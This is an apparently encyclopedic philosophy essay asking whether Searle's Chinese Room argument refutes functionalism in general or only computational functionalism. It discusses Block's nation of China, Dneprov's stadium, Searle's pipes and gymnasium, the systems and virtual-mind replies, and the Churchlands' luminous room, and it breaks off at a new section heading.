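# Does the Chinese Room argument apply to every functional organisation, or only to computer programs?

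## The Chinese Room and functional organisation

The Chinese Room is a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) published in 1980 to show that a computer cannot come to understand a language merely by running a program. In it, a man who knows no Chinese answers written Chinese questions by following rules for matching symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. "Understanding" here means grasping what the words mean.

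Searle argued against computational functionalism, which is one version of a more general view, functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines functionalism as the view that what makes a state a mental state of a particular type is how it functions in the system it belongs to, whatever its internal constitution. A state's functional role consists of its causes and effects. A system's functional organisation is the whole pattern of causal relations among its inputs, internal states and outputs. Computational functionalism adds that the roles that matter are computational, so running the right program is enough for a mind. A philosopher can accept functionalism and reject its computational version, so even if Searle is right about programs, it does not immediately follow that he is right about functional organisation in general.

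### The room and the argument

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) took as his example the programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate it, people answer no, although the story doesn't include this detail, and Schank's programs could give answers of the same kind. Some researchers concluded that the machine literally understood the story and that its program explained how people understand stories. Searle calls these two claims strong AI. He has no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for testing hypotheses about the mind.

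Searle tests a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked on the theory's principles. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back when others come in. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the batches "a script", "a story" and "questions", the rules "a program", and the symbols he returns "answers". They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. From outside, the two sets of answers are equally good. Yet he understands the English stories and none of the Chinese ones, although in the Chinese case he has everything that a computer has when it runs the program.

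The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* condenses Searle's argument into a short refutation of strong AI. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that would make any system running it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore strong AI is false. The word "system" matters because many critics grant that Searle would not understand Chinese, but hold that the whole system he is part of, or some mind distinct from his, would.

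A decade later Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, gave the argument a general form, with three axioms and a conclusion:

Axiom 1. A computer program is formal, that is, syntactic.

Axiom 2. The human mind has contents, that is, semantics.

Axiom 3. Syntax alone does not constitute semantics and does not suffice for it.

Conclusion. A program does not constitute a mind and does not suffice for one.

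Syntax concerns the shapes of symbols and the rules for combining them, and semantics concerns what symbols or thoughts are about. When Searle thinks about the last election, the English words that go through his mind are about the election because he attaches meanings to them, but he attaches none to the Chinese symbols.

Axiom 1 must mean that a program is purely formal, so that running it contributes only syntax, which is a stronger claim than its wording suggests. Brains also have formal features, and Searle grants that a brain instantiates any number of programs. If the axiom meant only that programs have formal features, a parallel argument would show that brains are not sufficient for minds, which he does not believe. Anyone who wants to turn the argument against functional organisation therefore has to replace this axiom. It is not obvious how, because a functional organisation is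 a pattern of causes and effects, whereas in Searle's account formal symbols have no causal powers except to bring about the next step while the machine is running.

Axiom 3 raises a similar difficulty. Searle says the room demonstrated it, but he also calls it a logical truth, true by definition. If it is a logical truth, it doesn't depend on an intuition about the man in the room, but it covers only what falls under the definition of syntax, and causal roles may well fall outside that definition. If it rests on the thought experiment, other thought experiments might extend it to more cases, but each would be open to the kind of doubt that critics have raised about the original.

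Searle says he has not tried to prove that a computer cannot think. Anything a program can simulate is a computer in a trivial sense, including the brain, and brains think. Nor has he tried to show that only biological systems can think, which he regards as "up for grabs". In the 1980 paper he treats whether Martians with brains made of different stuff could think as an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with a chemistry other than that of chlorophyll. In 1990 he allows that no logical principle prevents a computer from giving off consciousness as it gives off heat and a humming noise, though he considers the idea scientifically hopeless. In that case the consciousness would come from the physical hardware rather than the program.

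Searle takes himself to have refuted the claim that a system with the right program *must* be thinking, because running the program is all there is to thinking. An organisation is constitutively sufficient for understanding if having it is all there is to understanding. A weaker claim is that an organisation is lawfully sufficient, meaning that the laws of nature ensure that whatever has it also understands, even though the two are distinct. Someone might accept that understanding is more than a functional organisation and still hold that, in the actual world, anything with the right organisation understands.

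### States defined by their roles

A machine with no mind can help illustrate what functionalists are proposing. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Ned Block describes one that sells drinks for ten cents. It takes nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents), and it has two internal states, S1 and S2. Its behaviour depends on which coin it receives and which state it is in.

| | In S1 | In S2 |
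|---|---|---|
| A nickel arrives | no output; the machine goes into S2 | a drink; the machine goes into S1 |
| A dime arrives | a drink; the machine stays in S1 | a drink and a nickel; the machine goes into S1 |

The table specifies S1 and S2 only by how they connect with each other, with the coins and with the drinks. It does not include the notion of having five cents in hand, though it is natural to think of S2 that way. The states could be positions of a lever or charges in a circuit. Block adds that they could even be non-physical, provided they are connected in the right way.

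A device that goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey makes this precise. One takes everything in the table, strikes out the names "S1" and "S2", puts variables in their place, and begins with "there are". The result is the Ramsey sentence of the machine:

The machine has two states, P and Q. In P, a nickel yields nothing and moves the machine to Q, while a dime yields a drink and leaves it in P. In Q, a nickel yields a drink, a dime yields a drink and a nickel, and either coin moves the machine to P.

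Let T(P, Q) stand for everything after "such that". The definition of the first state is then:

x is in S1 if and only if ∃P ∃Q [T(P, Q) and x is in P].

The symbol ∃ means "there is". For S2, the last clause becomes "x is in Q". S1 and S2 do not appear on the right-hand side of either definition, so the definitions are not circular, although each state's role includes the other state. The words for coins and drinks remain, and only they refer to anything outside the pattern.

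Functionalists propose to treat mental states in the same way. They start with a psychological theory that has words for mental states, inputs and outputs. They replace all the mental words at once with variables, and define each mental state as whatever occupies its place in the pattern. In Block's toy theory, skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and a cry of "ouch", and worry wrinkles the brow. Being in pain is then defined as being in the first of two states, where skin damage causes the first state, the first causes the second and the cry, and the second wrinkles the brow.

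The toy theory is obviously too simple. As Block points out, one could easily build a device with artificial skin, a brow, a recorded "ouch" and two suitably connected states, and it would feel no pain. The functionalist's bold hypothesis is that, for some much richer theory, anything that satisfied the definition would have the mental state. Some functionalists take this theory from common sense, as an analysis of what mental words mean, and others expect to get it from scientific psychology.

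The same treatment applies to understanding. *What is functionalism?* (Block, 1996) describes the functionalist view that understanding the word "momentum" is being in a certain functional state. On one version, the word must have a certain role in thinking, solving problems and planning. A functionalist who says this about every word can explain what the man in the room lacks. The Chinese characters do not play the role in his thinking and planning that the word "hamburger" plays. So the room by itself is a problem only for functionalists who think that his following the rules is enough to give the characters their role, whether in him or in some larger system.

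### Programs, running programs and causal organisations

People often use "program" to mean three different things, and the argument looks different depending on which one is meant. An abstract program is a mathematical object, like the drinks table considered apart from any machine, and has no location and no effects. A running program is a physical process in which a particular system carries out the steps of the abstract program. A causal organisation is the pattern of what causes what in a system, including what would cause what in circumstances that never arise.

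A bucket of water shows why the counterfactual part is needed. Block considers a simple machine that counts spoken "ones" and announces whether their number so far is odd or even. Suppose someone shouts "one" at a bucket, and later shouts "one" again. Afterwards one can pair the physical condition of the water at the first shout with one state of the counting machine, and its condition at the second shout with the other state. One can likewise pair the heat that the bucket gives off or absorbs with "odd" and "even". On paper the bucket has now gone through the program. Block replies that a real realisation must satisfy the conditionals in the table: if a different input had come, the system would have gone into the state that the table prescribes for that input. The bucket fails this test. A running program in the demanding sense is therefore more than a description that somebody lays over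 a physical object, and whatever runs a program in this sense has a causal organisation that matches it. (Searle has his own reasons for thinking that syntax is observer-relative, that is, present in a thing only because someone interprets it so.)

A computer that simulates a system may not have that system's functional organisation. A laptop can simulate every state and transition of a drinks machine, but it takes keystrokes instead of coins and displays a word instead of delivering a drink. By Block's definition, it therefore lacks the functional organisation of a drinks machine, which requires accepting nickels and dimes and dispensing drinks. The difference may matter less for minds. Block notes that functionalists who draw on scientific psychology can count signals in sensory and motor neurons as inputs and outputs, and a suitably wired computer could supply those signals.

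A second ground concerns a system's internal processes. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, observe that a biological functionalist might take the role of pain to include effects on hormones and bodily regulation, which go beyond data processing. They also write that computational functionalism has to assume that a computer can in principle reproduce the brain's relevant dynamics, that this is feasible on physically possible hardware, and that the simulation preserves whatever functional organisation mental states depend on. The last assumption separates programs from organisations most directly, because someone could grant that a program predicts everything the brain does and still ask whether the computer's parts have the same causal relations to each other as the brain's parts. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, similarly remarks that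 once psychologists have broken a mental capacity down into mechanical processes, it is a further assumption that those processes are algorithmic. He thinks people often make this assumption without much justification.

### Material, grain and reach

Functionalists have always emphasised that very different things can play the same role. A carburettor is whatever mixes fuel and air in an engine, and a heart is whatever pumps the blood, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium. The physical state that plays a functional role in a given system is the realiser of that role, and a role is multiply realisable if it can have different realisers in different systems. S1 might have a mechanical realiser in one drinks machine and an electronic one in another. Physical things of the same type can also play different roles, as the same type of transistor can in different machines.

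Functionalists used this against the view that pain is a type of brain state. If something could fill the role in a creature without a brain, that creature could be in pain. Block says that a difference in materials alone proves little. Wood and metal can have the same temperature, and temperature is still a microphysical magnitude, because their molecules have the same average energy. Functionalists argue that nobody can think of a plausible physical property that all possible realisers of S1 share and nothing else has.

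Chandaria and colleagues also caution that even if several materials can realise a role, it does not follow that every material can. Searle likes to describe computers built from beer cans and powered by windmills. The description is fair for an abstract program, which requires only that the material be able to carry out its steps, but beer cans may be unable to realise a richer causal organisation. A critic who wants to show that an organisation is present without understanding must therefore first establish that the organisation is present.

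How much has to be present depends on the grain of the description. A coarse description groups together detailed states that are alike in some respect and ignores the differences within each group. For example, describing the drinks machine as something that takes coins and gives out drinks and the right change leaves out S1 and S2, so machines with quite different insides fit the description. A finer description might divide S2 into several states according to which spring is holding which lever, and fewer machines would fit it. A functional description of a person might stop at beliefs and desires, or go down to the firing of single neurons. Block reports that the philosopher William Lycan suggested functionalists should include much of human physiology in the theory from which they draw their definitions, to avoid attributing minds to things that have none.

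If a thought experiment copies an organisation only at a coarse grain, a functionalist can reply that understanding depends on organisation at a finer grain. The man in the room and a Chinese speaker may share inputs, outputs and, if strong AI has found the right program, a program as well, but they need not share anything at the level of neurons. As the grain becomes finer, however, fewer things apart from brains will have the organisation, and it eventually becomes hard to distinguish the thesis that organisation is what matters from the thesis that brains are what matter.

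Roles also differ in how far they extend. Block calls inputs and outputs "short-arm" if they stop at the surface of the body and "long-arm" if they include the objects that a person sees and handles. A short-arm description of the drinks machine refers to discs of a certain size and weight in the slot, which a well-made counterfeit fits as well as a nickel does, while a long-arm description refers to nickels. The difference matters for mental states because, according to plausible arguments by Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, believing that water is wet requires a causal connection with water. A person's double on a planet with a different but similar liquid would therefore lack that belief, even if the two were alike from the skin inwards. Block accordingly restricts functionalism to "narrow" states, those whose conditions lie within the person. But a functionalist about understanding could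 equally use long-arm roles. The man in the room has never encountered hamburgers under their Chinese name, and a long-arm functionalist might argue that this fully explains why he doesn't understand the name.

Chandaria and colleagues distinguish at least five varieties of functionalism, which differ in the level of detail and scope of the organisation they consider. Their subject is consciousness, but one can also ask whether understanding depends on each of these levels of organisation.

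| Level | What matters at this level | A view that Chandaria and colleagues place there |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | inputs and outputs alone | analytic behaviourism, on which talk of mental states is shorthand for behaviour and dispositions to behave |
| Computational | the algorithms that lead from inputs to outputs | global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when it goes out to many specialised processes at once |
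| Intrinsic causal structure | the causal structure of the physical system itself | integrated information theory, on which experience depends on how the parts of a system act on one another as a whole |
| Organismic | the functions of a living body | Anil Seth's "beast machine" theory, which ties experience to the body's regulation of itself |
| Organism and environment | the coupling of an organism with its surroundings | enactivism, which ties the mind to an organism's active dealings with the world |

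Chandaria and colleagues include a level if a serious theory of consciousness locates the essential features there and the next coarser level cannot capture them. They would add levels if new theories required them, so the number five has no deep significance. The levels may not all have defenders when the topic is understanding, because many philosophers hold that a system could understand without being conscious, or be conscious without understanding.

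Still, the list helps show which views the Chinese Room argument challenges on its own. If the argument succeeds, it refutes functionalism at the computational level, and also at the behavioural level, because the room has the right inputs and outputs. It does not refute the other three views, since nobody who holds one of them expected a man with a rule book to have the required organisation. Chandaria and colleagues discuss Searle's own position both among the organismic theories and among those that tie consciousness to a particular material. On at least the first classification, Searle himself would belong to the wider functionalist family.

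Chandaria and colleagues also discuss another of Searle's arguments, which people easily confuse with the Chinese Room. Searle points out that nobody can digest a pizza by simulating digestion or drive a car on simulated petrol, and he thinks it equally obvious that a simulated brain will not produce what a brain produces. Chandaria and colleagues reply that although a simulated hurricane gets nobody wet, a simulated calculator really does add. Whether the mind is more like the hurricane or the calculator depends on the level at which the mind is found, and the comparison with digestion assumes an answer. This seems right, but it does not answer the Chinese Room, where Searle denies that understanding is like addition for a separate reason, because he can carry out all the steps and still not understand. The reply does show that the digestion and petrol examples cannot extend Searle's conclusion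 from programs to functional organisation in general. An artificial stomach that broke down real food would digest it, because it would have the right causal organisation in contact with the right inputs.

### Two claims

It is now possible to state what is at issue.

The program claim: no program, by being run, is sufficient for understanding.

The organisation claim: no functional organisation of any kind is by itself sufficient for understanding.

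The program claim is Searle's conclusion, narrowed from minds in general to understanding. The organisation claim extends this to all functional organisations, at every grain and with short-arm or long-arm roles, whether or not a program can capture them. Each claim has a constitutive and a lawful reading. On the constitutive reading of the organisation claim, understanding never consists merely in having a functional organisation. On the stronger, lawful reading, the laws of nature permit, for every functional organisation, a system that has it but does not understand.

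The organisation claim entails the program claim, because running a program, in the sense that excludes the bucket, means having a certain causal organisation. The program claim does not entail the organisation claim, because running programs are only some of the things that have functional organisations. Even if no running program understands in virtue of its program, some other organisation could be enough for understanding, perhaps that of a living brain in continuous contact with its surroundings, and running a program would not guarantee that organisation.

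Brains have functional organisations and understand, which is consistent with the organisation claim. According to the claim, organisation alone is not enough for understanding, so a duplicate of a brain's organisation in another material would not necessarily understand. It could understand if the material supplied whatever else is necessary. Searle's remark that computers may think, though not by running programs, has the same form.

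According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle's broader argument aims to refute functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states, and counts especially against its computational version. His 2010 restatement, which the Encyclopedia quotes, suggests why he thought the argument applied so widely. The class of systems that run the same program is defined without mentioning their physical realisation, and he says such a definition must leave out the specific biological powers by which brains cause cognition. The same is true of a functional organisation described without mentioning its material. A functionalist will accept that the description leaves these powers out but reply that they make no difference to understanding, and the 2010 passage gives no independent argument that they do. It is therefore an open question whether Searle's case against programs also counts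 against functionalism as a whole, and there are three ways of trying to show that it does.

One approach is to devise further thought experiments in which water pipes, a gymnasium full of people or the population of a nation take over the causal roles of the parts of a brain, apparently without producing any understanding.

Another way to extend the argument beyond computer programs is to widen the premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, on the ground that causal roles determine what a state means no better than formal symbols do.

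The most general way to extend the Chinese Room argument to every functional organisation is to argue that a causal role consists entirely in relations to other things, whereas understanding is intrinsic, a feature that a thinker has in its own right. On this view, no pattern of causal roles, however fine-grained, could amount to understanding.

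## Water pipes, the gymnasium and the nation

The thought experiments that might carry Searle's conclusion beyond programs mostly follow one recipe. Take a functional organisation that, according to functionalists, is enough for a mind. Imagine something bizarre that has this organisation, such as a crowd of people who pass each other messages without knowing what the messages are for. It seems absurd that the crowd as a whole understands anything, so the organisation cannot be enough. In steps:

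1. Some possible system has organisation O, although none of its parts understands.
2. The system as a whole does not understand either.
3. So O is not by itself sufficient for understanding.
4. One can construct such a case for every functional organisation.
5. So no functional organisation is by itself sufficient for understanding.

Step 3 follows if a system has O and does not understand, whatever its parts are like. The parts' ignorance serves only to make step 2 look right.

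The kind of possibility that step 1 requires depends on how one reads the organisation claim. On the constitutive reading, understanding is a certain organisation, so neither could exist without the other under any laws of nature. A system that could exist only under different laws is therefore enough for step 1. On the lawful reading, the actual laws of nature must permit the system.

### Five strange realisers

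The oldest of these cases comes from "The Game", a short story that the Soviet physicist and writer Anatoly Dneprov published in 1961. *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (hardproblem.ru, 2018) includes an English translation. In the story, a Professor Zarubin persuades the 1,400 delegates at a congress of young mathematicians to spend a Sunday in a stadium. They sit in numbered rows, and each of them receives binary numbers from a neighbour, performs a simple operation on them and passes on the result. The narrator cuts off everything after the first four digits. The next day Zarubin asks whether anyone speaks Portuguese. Nobody does, but together they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. They had acted as the parts of a Ural, a Soviet computer. The Georgian delegation was its memory, the Ukrainians held the rules of grammar and the Russians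 held the dictionary.

The last word of the translation comes out garbled. Zarubin infers that somebody left early or broke the rules, and the narrator remembers a bored student who walked out. One person's actions changed the output, so the crowd differs from the bucket of water, which one can merely describe as running a program.

In a 1974 talk at MIT, Lawrence Davis used a similar idea against functionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Daniel Dennett's report of the talk. Suppose some functionalist theory of pain is true, whatever its details, and a system satisfies it using telephone lines and offices full of clerks instead of nerve fibres. The system might be a giant robot with the clerks inside. Once the clerks have done their work, the theory implies that the robot is in real pain, even if the clerks are indifferent.

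Block first imagines a body that looks human but has a group of little men in its head. Signals from the sense organs switch on lights, buttons work the nerves that move the body, and a card on the wall shows a letter for the current state. One man's only task is to press button 191 and change the card to M when the card shows G and light 17 goes on. Each of the others carries out a different entry in the same machine table, which is a vastly larger version of the drinks machine's table and describes a particular human being. Block then replaces the little men with the billion inhabitants of China. They have two-way radios, satellites display the letter, and together they run the body for an hour. An hour is long enough because a system's organisation at a given time includes what it would do if it received other inputs. Block also sees no reason why the nation's slowness should matter, since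 people might one day meet intelligent beings whose conversations they could follow only with time-lapse photography.

Retellings of Block's example, such as the one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, often have each citizen act as one neuron and telephone the next ones. The organisation in Block's original is different, because the citizens carry out lines of a table and nothing about them need correspond to anything in a brain.

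Searle uses the water pipes to answer the suggestion that a program would understand Chinese if it simulated, neuron by neuron, the brain of a Chinese speaker. He imagines the man in the room operating a system of pipes and valves instead of handling baskets of symbols. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse, a junction between neurons, in the speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open and shut, and the Chinese answer comes out at the far end. Searle concludes that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

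The gymnasium is a reply to connectionism, an approach to AI based on networks of simple units that excite or inhibit one another in parallel. Searle imagines a hall full of men who speak only English and act as the units and connections of such a network. In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Copeland has the men pass each other plastic tokens, green for excitation and red for inhibition, with the number of tokens representing the strength of the connection. Each man has a list of whom to give tokens to, and a trainer shouts changes to the lists while the network is learning. The gymnasium eventually answers Chinese questions correctly, though nobody in it knows any Chinese.

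| Case | What the parts carry out | What the whole is supposed to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Dneprov's stadium | the operations of a computer | thought |
| Davis's robot | whatever the true functionalist theory of pain requires | pain |
| Block's nation | a machine table that describes a person | experience above all, and perhaps any mental state |
| Searle's pipes | the firings at a Chinese speaker's synapses | understanding |
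| Searle's gymnasium | the workings of a neural network | understanding |

Dneprov's and Block's cases, as written, concern organisations that a program or a machine table captures, so they don't take the argument far beyond the original room. The other three cases might take it further. Copeland remarks that the gymnasium argument, if it worked, would prove more than Searle claims. It would show that no network of that design can think, and such a network need not manipulate symbols.

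A second mismatch is that Davis and Block are mainly concerned with pain and experience rather than understanding. Someone could agree with them that the nation of China would feel nothing and still think it would understand Chinese, unless understanding requires consciousness. In his later work, Searle closely ties understanding to consciousness.

### Asking the operator

The original room gives unusually direct evidence for step 2, because Searle imagines himself as the operator and presumably would know whether he understood Chinese. Copeland observes that Searle treats the operator's denial that he understands Chinese as beyond correction throughout the argument, and does not defend this.

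The pipes and the gymnasium offer nothing comparable. The man at the valves can report that he understands no Chinese, but functionalists never supposed that he would. Each player in the gymnasium can likewise report only on their own understanding. If somebody asks the gymnasium as a whole, in Chinese, whether it understands Chinese, the answer will be yes, but neither side can take that answer at face value without already assuming who is right. So the judgement that the whole understands nothing is an intuition people have when looking at it from outside.

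Defenders of the systems reply say that the man in the room is only a part, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rule book, paper and symbols understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could learn the rules and symbols by heart, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either. This is clever because the argument again relies on a man's report about himself rather than a judgement about a room.

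Some people respond that the man now contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. He adds that the only reason to believe in a second understander is that a program produces the right answers, and that whether this is reason enough is the point in dispute. This objection is fair against anyone who claims to have proved that the subsystem understands, but weaker against someone who says only that Searle has not ruled it out.

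The memorising answer assumes that if a person cannot do something, no part of him can do it either. Copeland rejects this principle. In his counterexample, researchers imprint a program on a small area of a kidnapped man's cortex. The program proves theorems in tense logic, a branch of logic that deals with time. Formulas go in and proofs come out through wires, while the man watches the screen and understands none of it. A part of him can prove theorems that he cannot. Searle might insist that the man can prove them without realising it. But then the man's denial would no longer settle what he can do, and the memorising answer relies on such a denial.

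According to the virtual mind reply, what understands might be a mind that the running system creates, rather than the system itself. This mind would be distinct from both the operator and the hardware, somewhat as one games console can run several characters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to the first commentaries on Searle's paper and reports that Tim Maudlin argued in 1989 that Searle had done nothing to exclude separate minds within one physical system. David Cole supported the idea with a room that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language express different memories and opinions, and each respondent denies knowing the other's language. The answers suggest that there are two people. Since they differ from each other, they can't both be identical with the operator, or with the one system that produces them.

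Cole concludes only that if running the program creates any understanding, the one who understands is not the operator, so the operator's ignorance is irrelevant. This doesn't show that there is any understanding, and the physicist Roger Penrose thinks there isn't. He imagines the room expanded to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing, and finds it very implausible that some disembodied understanding accompanies their work without affecting their own consciousness. He may be right, but this is again a judgement from outside the system.

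Searle could memorise every player's list in the gymnasium and work through all the exchanges of tokens in his head, one after another. His 1980 paper proposes the same for the water pipes, with the man memorising their formal structure and performing the "neuron firings" in imagination. This may be enough for the program claim, provided that serial and parallel systems which compute the same thing count as equivalent. The organisation claim, however, is about what causes what. In the gymnasium, one player's tokens make another player act, whereas the memoriser only recalls one entry after another. He simulates the organisation of the gymnasium, but it is doubtful that he has it. If he doesn't, his report that he understands nothing is about a different organisation.

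### From the parts to the whole

If nobody can report on the gymnasium as a whole, the main support for step 2 seems to be that nobody in the gymnasium understands Chinese. Copeland regards this inference as a fallacy. If Bill the cleaner has never sold pyjamas to Korea, it does not follow that the company he works for hasn't. Copeland thinks the mistake is even plainer in the gymnasium than in the room. He claims only that the argument fails to rule out understanding in either case.

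Brains provide a real counterexample to the inference. In *Could a Machine Think?*, their reply to Searle in *Scientific American*, Churchland and Churchland point out that no neuron understands English, although a whole brain does. In Dneprov's earlier story, Golovin, a delegate with a passion for cybernetics, makes much the same point. He objects that the players acted like neurons, and that nobody thinks a single neuron has thoughts of its own. Zarubin retorts that in that case the air over the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the players could conceive of. Golovin sits down, but he gives up too easily, because Zarubin has only described the consequence and made it sound silly.

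Cole imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious and notices when its neighbours release chemicals onto it. The neurons would find it hard to believe that this activity produces someone who understands English, but they would be wrong. Ray Kurzweil likewise treats the man in the room as only an implementer, whose ignorance has no bearing on whether the system understands. Margaret Boden, also reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that the room is still persuasive because readers imagine themselves in the implementer's place, even though a computer's processor has no point of view.

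Block admits that a lump of grey tissue looks no more suited to having experiences than a crowd of little men does. But he says people know that they have both brains and experiences, and this knowledge overrides any doubt that creatures with brains have experiences. Nobody has such knowledge about the nation of China. Its cries and winces don't help show that it has experiences either, because its designers built it to mimic human ones, which is enough to explain them.

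He also considers what he should say if an X-ray showed thousands of trained fleas running his own head. He might then not know for certain that he had experiences, so his doubt would extend to himself. Or he might know, in which case at least one flea-head would have experiences. But this assumes the very thing he doubts. He compares it to asking a man who doubts that God exists what he would say if he turned out to be God.

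This is a good defence of a doubt, but the organisation claim needs more than that. If nobody can tell whether the nation of China would understand anything, then neither functionalists nor their critics have shown whether its organisation is sufficient for understanding. Step 2 is the unqualified claim that the system does not understand, and the difference between what people know about brains and what they know about crowds cannot support it.

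Block's argument relies on more than intuition, which can be wrong. People once found it obvious that the earth stands still, and linguists overrule speakers who reject "The horse raced past the barn fell", which is grammatical though hard to follow. Block's principle is that we should not accept a doctrine with an absurd consequence if there is no independent reason to believe the consequence, no way of explaining the absurdity away and no good reason to believe the doctrine. The force of the nation of China example therefore depends on how strong the case for functionalism is, and a philosopher with good arguments for functionalism may decide to accept the consequence.

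One way to explain away the absurdity is to argue that people picture far too small a system. Churchland and Churchland calculate that copying a human brain, with one person for each neuron and a fast-running child for each connection, would take at least 10¹⁴ people, since there are 10¹¹ neurons with over 10³ connections each. That is the population of more than 10,000 earths, so someone who pictures a gymnasium is picturing something without the organisation in question. If someone did build the full version, with every pathway in place, they say the default assumption should be that it would think, though they allow that there is no guarantee.

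Copeland turns this into a dilemma. The argument depends on an inference from the crowd to the network it copies. If the copy is rough, we can't infer anything about the network from the crowd's failings, just as a simulated stomach's inability to digest food doesn't show that real stomachs can't digest it. If the copy is exact, the players must reproduce perhaps a quadrillion connections, and a world where they could do this would be so unlike ours that Copeland has no firm intuitions about it.

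The dilemma seems most damaging to the lawful reading, which requires a system that the laws of nature permit. On the constitutive reading, a critic can stipulate that the crowd has the right organisation, and Block says he needs only this kind of possibility. But the critic must then trust an intuition about a system that nobody can really picture.

### Parts with minds of their own

The crowds may seem mindless because they are made up of people who already have minds. When Hilary Putnam proposed in 1967 that pain is a functional state, he added the condition that nothing that feels pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of organisation needed for pain. He wanted to avoid treating a swarm of bees as a single thing that feels pain. The same condition might exclude the stadium, the nation and the gymnasium, and a functionalist about understanding could adopt a version of it.

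Block tries several ways to make the clause precise. If it excludes only systems *all* of whose parts have such an organisation, it does not exclude his robot, whose mechanical body has none. If it excludes every system with *any* such part, it implies that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites cannot feel pain. The best version excludes systems in which parts with minds play a crucial role in giving the whole its organisation.

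Block offers a science-fiction counterexample to this version. In a distant region of the universe, people smaller than electrons build tiny spaceships and fly them to imitate the behaviour of elementary particles, producing large amounts of what passes for oxygen and carbon. Human colonists arrive, breathe this matter and grow their food in it, and over a few years it replaces nearly all the matter in their bodies. The colonists now consist of parts with minds, and those parts play a crucial role in everything that happens in the colonists' brains. Block thinks the colonists would feel and think just as before, since the electrochemical workings of their synapses would be the same, and so Putnam's clause excludes too much.

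Putnam's condition also excludes too little. Pipes have no minds, so if automatic valves replace the man who works them, the condition does not exclude the system. Anyone who found the plumbing mindless before will presumably still find it so.

Block concludes from the colonists example that people's intuitions about whether a thing has a mind seem to depend on whether it resembles human beings in its psychology and neurophysiology, not on whether there are minds inside it. Unlike the colonists, the nation of China need not have this resemblance, which Block considers a reasonable basis for withholding belief that the nation has a mind.

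The colonists are a problem for the organisation claim, however, because they show that not every bizarre realiser strikes people as mindless. They are as strange a realiser as any in this literature, with crews of pilots reproducing the behaviour of electrons, yet the verdict is that they have minds. A functionalist can say that the colonists keep their minds because the copying preserves their organisation in very fine detail, while the nation of China copies a person only at the level of a machine table. If that explanation is right, step 4 is doubtful, because the intuition that the whole lacks a mind disappears once the copy is fine enough. A critic can answer that the new matter also has every chemical power of the old, so the case does not show that organisation rather than chemistry is responsible.

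### The luminous room and the large gymnasium

Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the man and his rule book together do not understand Chinese, but they object to the general lesson he draws and offer a parallel argument to show what is wrong with it. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagine an opponent who argues that electricity and magnetism are forces, that the essential property of light is luminance, and that forces by themselves neither constitute luminance nor suffice for it. The opponent concludes that electricity and magnetism neither constitute light nor suffice for it. To support the third premise, the opponent describes a man in a dark room who waves a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell he is producing electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black.

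The opponent is wrong. The man moves the magnet too slowly by a factor of about 10¹⁵, so the waves are far too long and weak for human eyes to see. But in the 1860s Maxwell could not have used the room to prove the opponent wrong. He could only have replied that the third premise begs the question, that the dark room shows nothing about the nature of light, and that the question would have to be settled by further research. The Churchlands think defenders of AI should give the same reply to the Chinese Room.

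Searle replies that the two cases differ. The explanation of light is entirely causal, and physicists could investigate what electromagnetic radiation does. Formal symbols have no physical powers to investigate, and the hardware's physical powers do not help the case for strong AI.

This reply is a substantial defence of the program claim, but someone who wants to extend the conclusion to all functional organisations cannot use it. Functional organisations are causal patterns, and there may well be more to learn about what they cause. The luminous room is therefore a more serious objection to the organisation claim than to the program claim, which was its original target. A critic could respond that the causal powers belong to the realisers and not to the pattern, but this would need an argument, which the gymnasium was supposed to provide.

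Searle takes the Churchlands to be suggesting that a big enough gymnasium might have mental features that emerge from its size and complexity, as brains have features that single neurons lack. He grants that this is "a possibility" but says it has nothing to do with computation. He argues that the man in the room can do every computation the gymnasium does without coming to understand Chinese, so if the gymnasium has a mind, something other than computation must be responsible.

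The concession does not weaken the program claim, but it removes the gymnasium from the evidence for the organisation claim, since step 2 requires that the gymnasium not understand, and Searle allows that it might. It also raises the question of what the something else could be. Complexity is largely a matter of how many parts a system has and how they interact, which are features of its functional organisation. Searle could instead attribute any understanding to the players' flesh and blood, as he attributes a computer's heat to its hardware, but nothing in the example favours that explanation.

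Searle could also accept that the organisation of a large gymnasium brings about understanding and still deny that understanding consists in having that organisation, so the constitutive reading would still stand. Supporting the lawful reading requires a case where the organisation is present without understanding, and on Searle's own account the gymnasium may not be one. His argument that the gymnasium lacks understanding relies on the man in the room, and applies only to what one man can reproduce by following rules.

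## What a person following rules can reproduce

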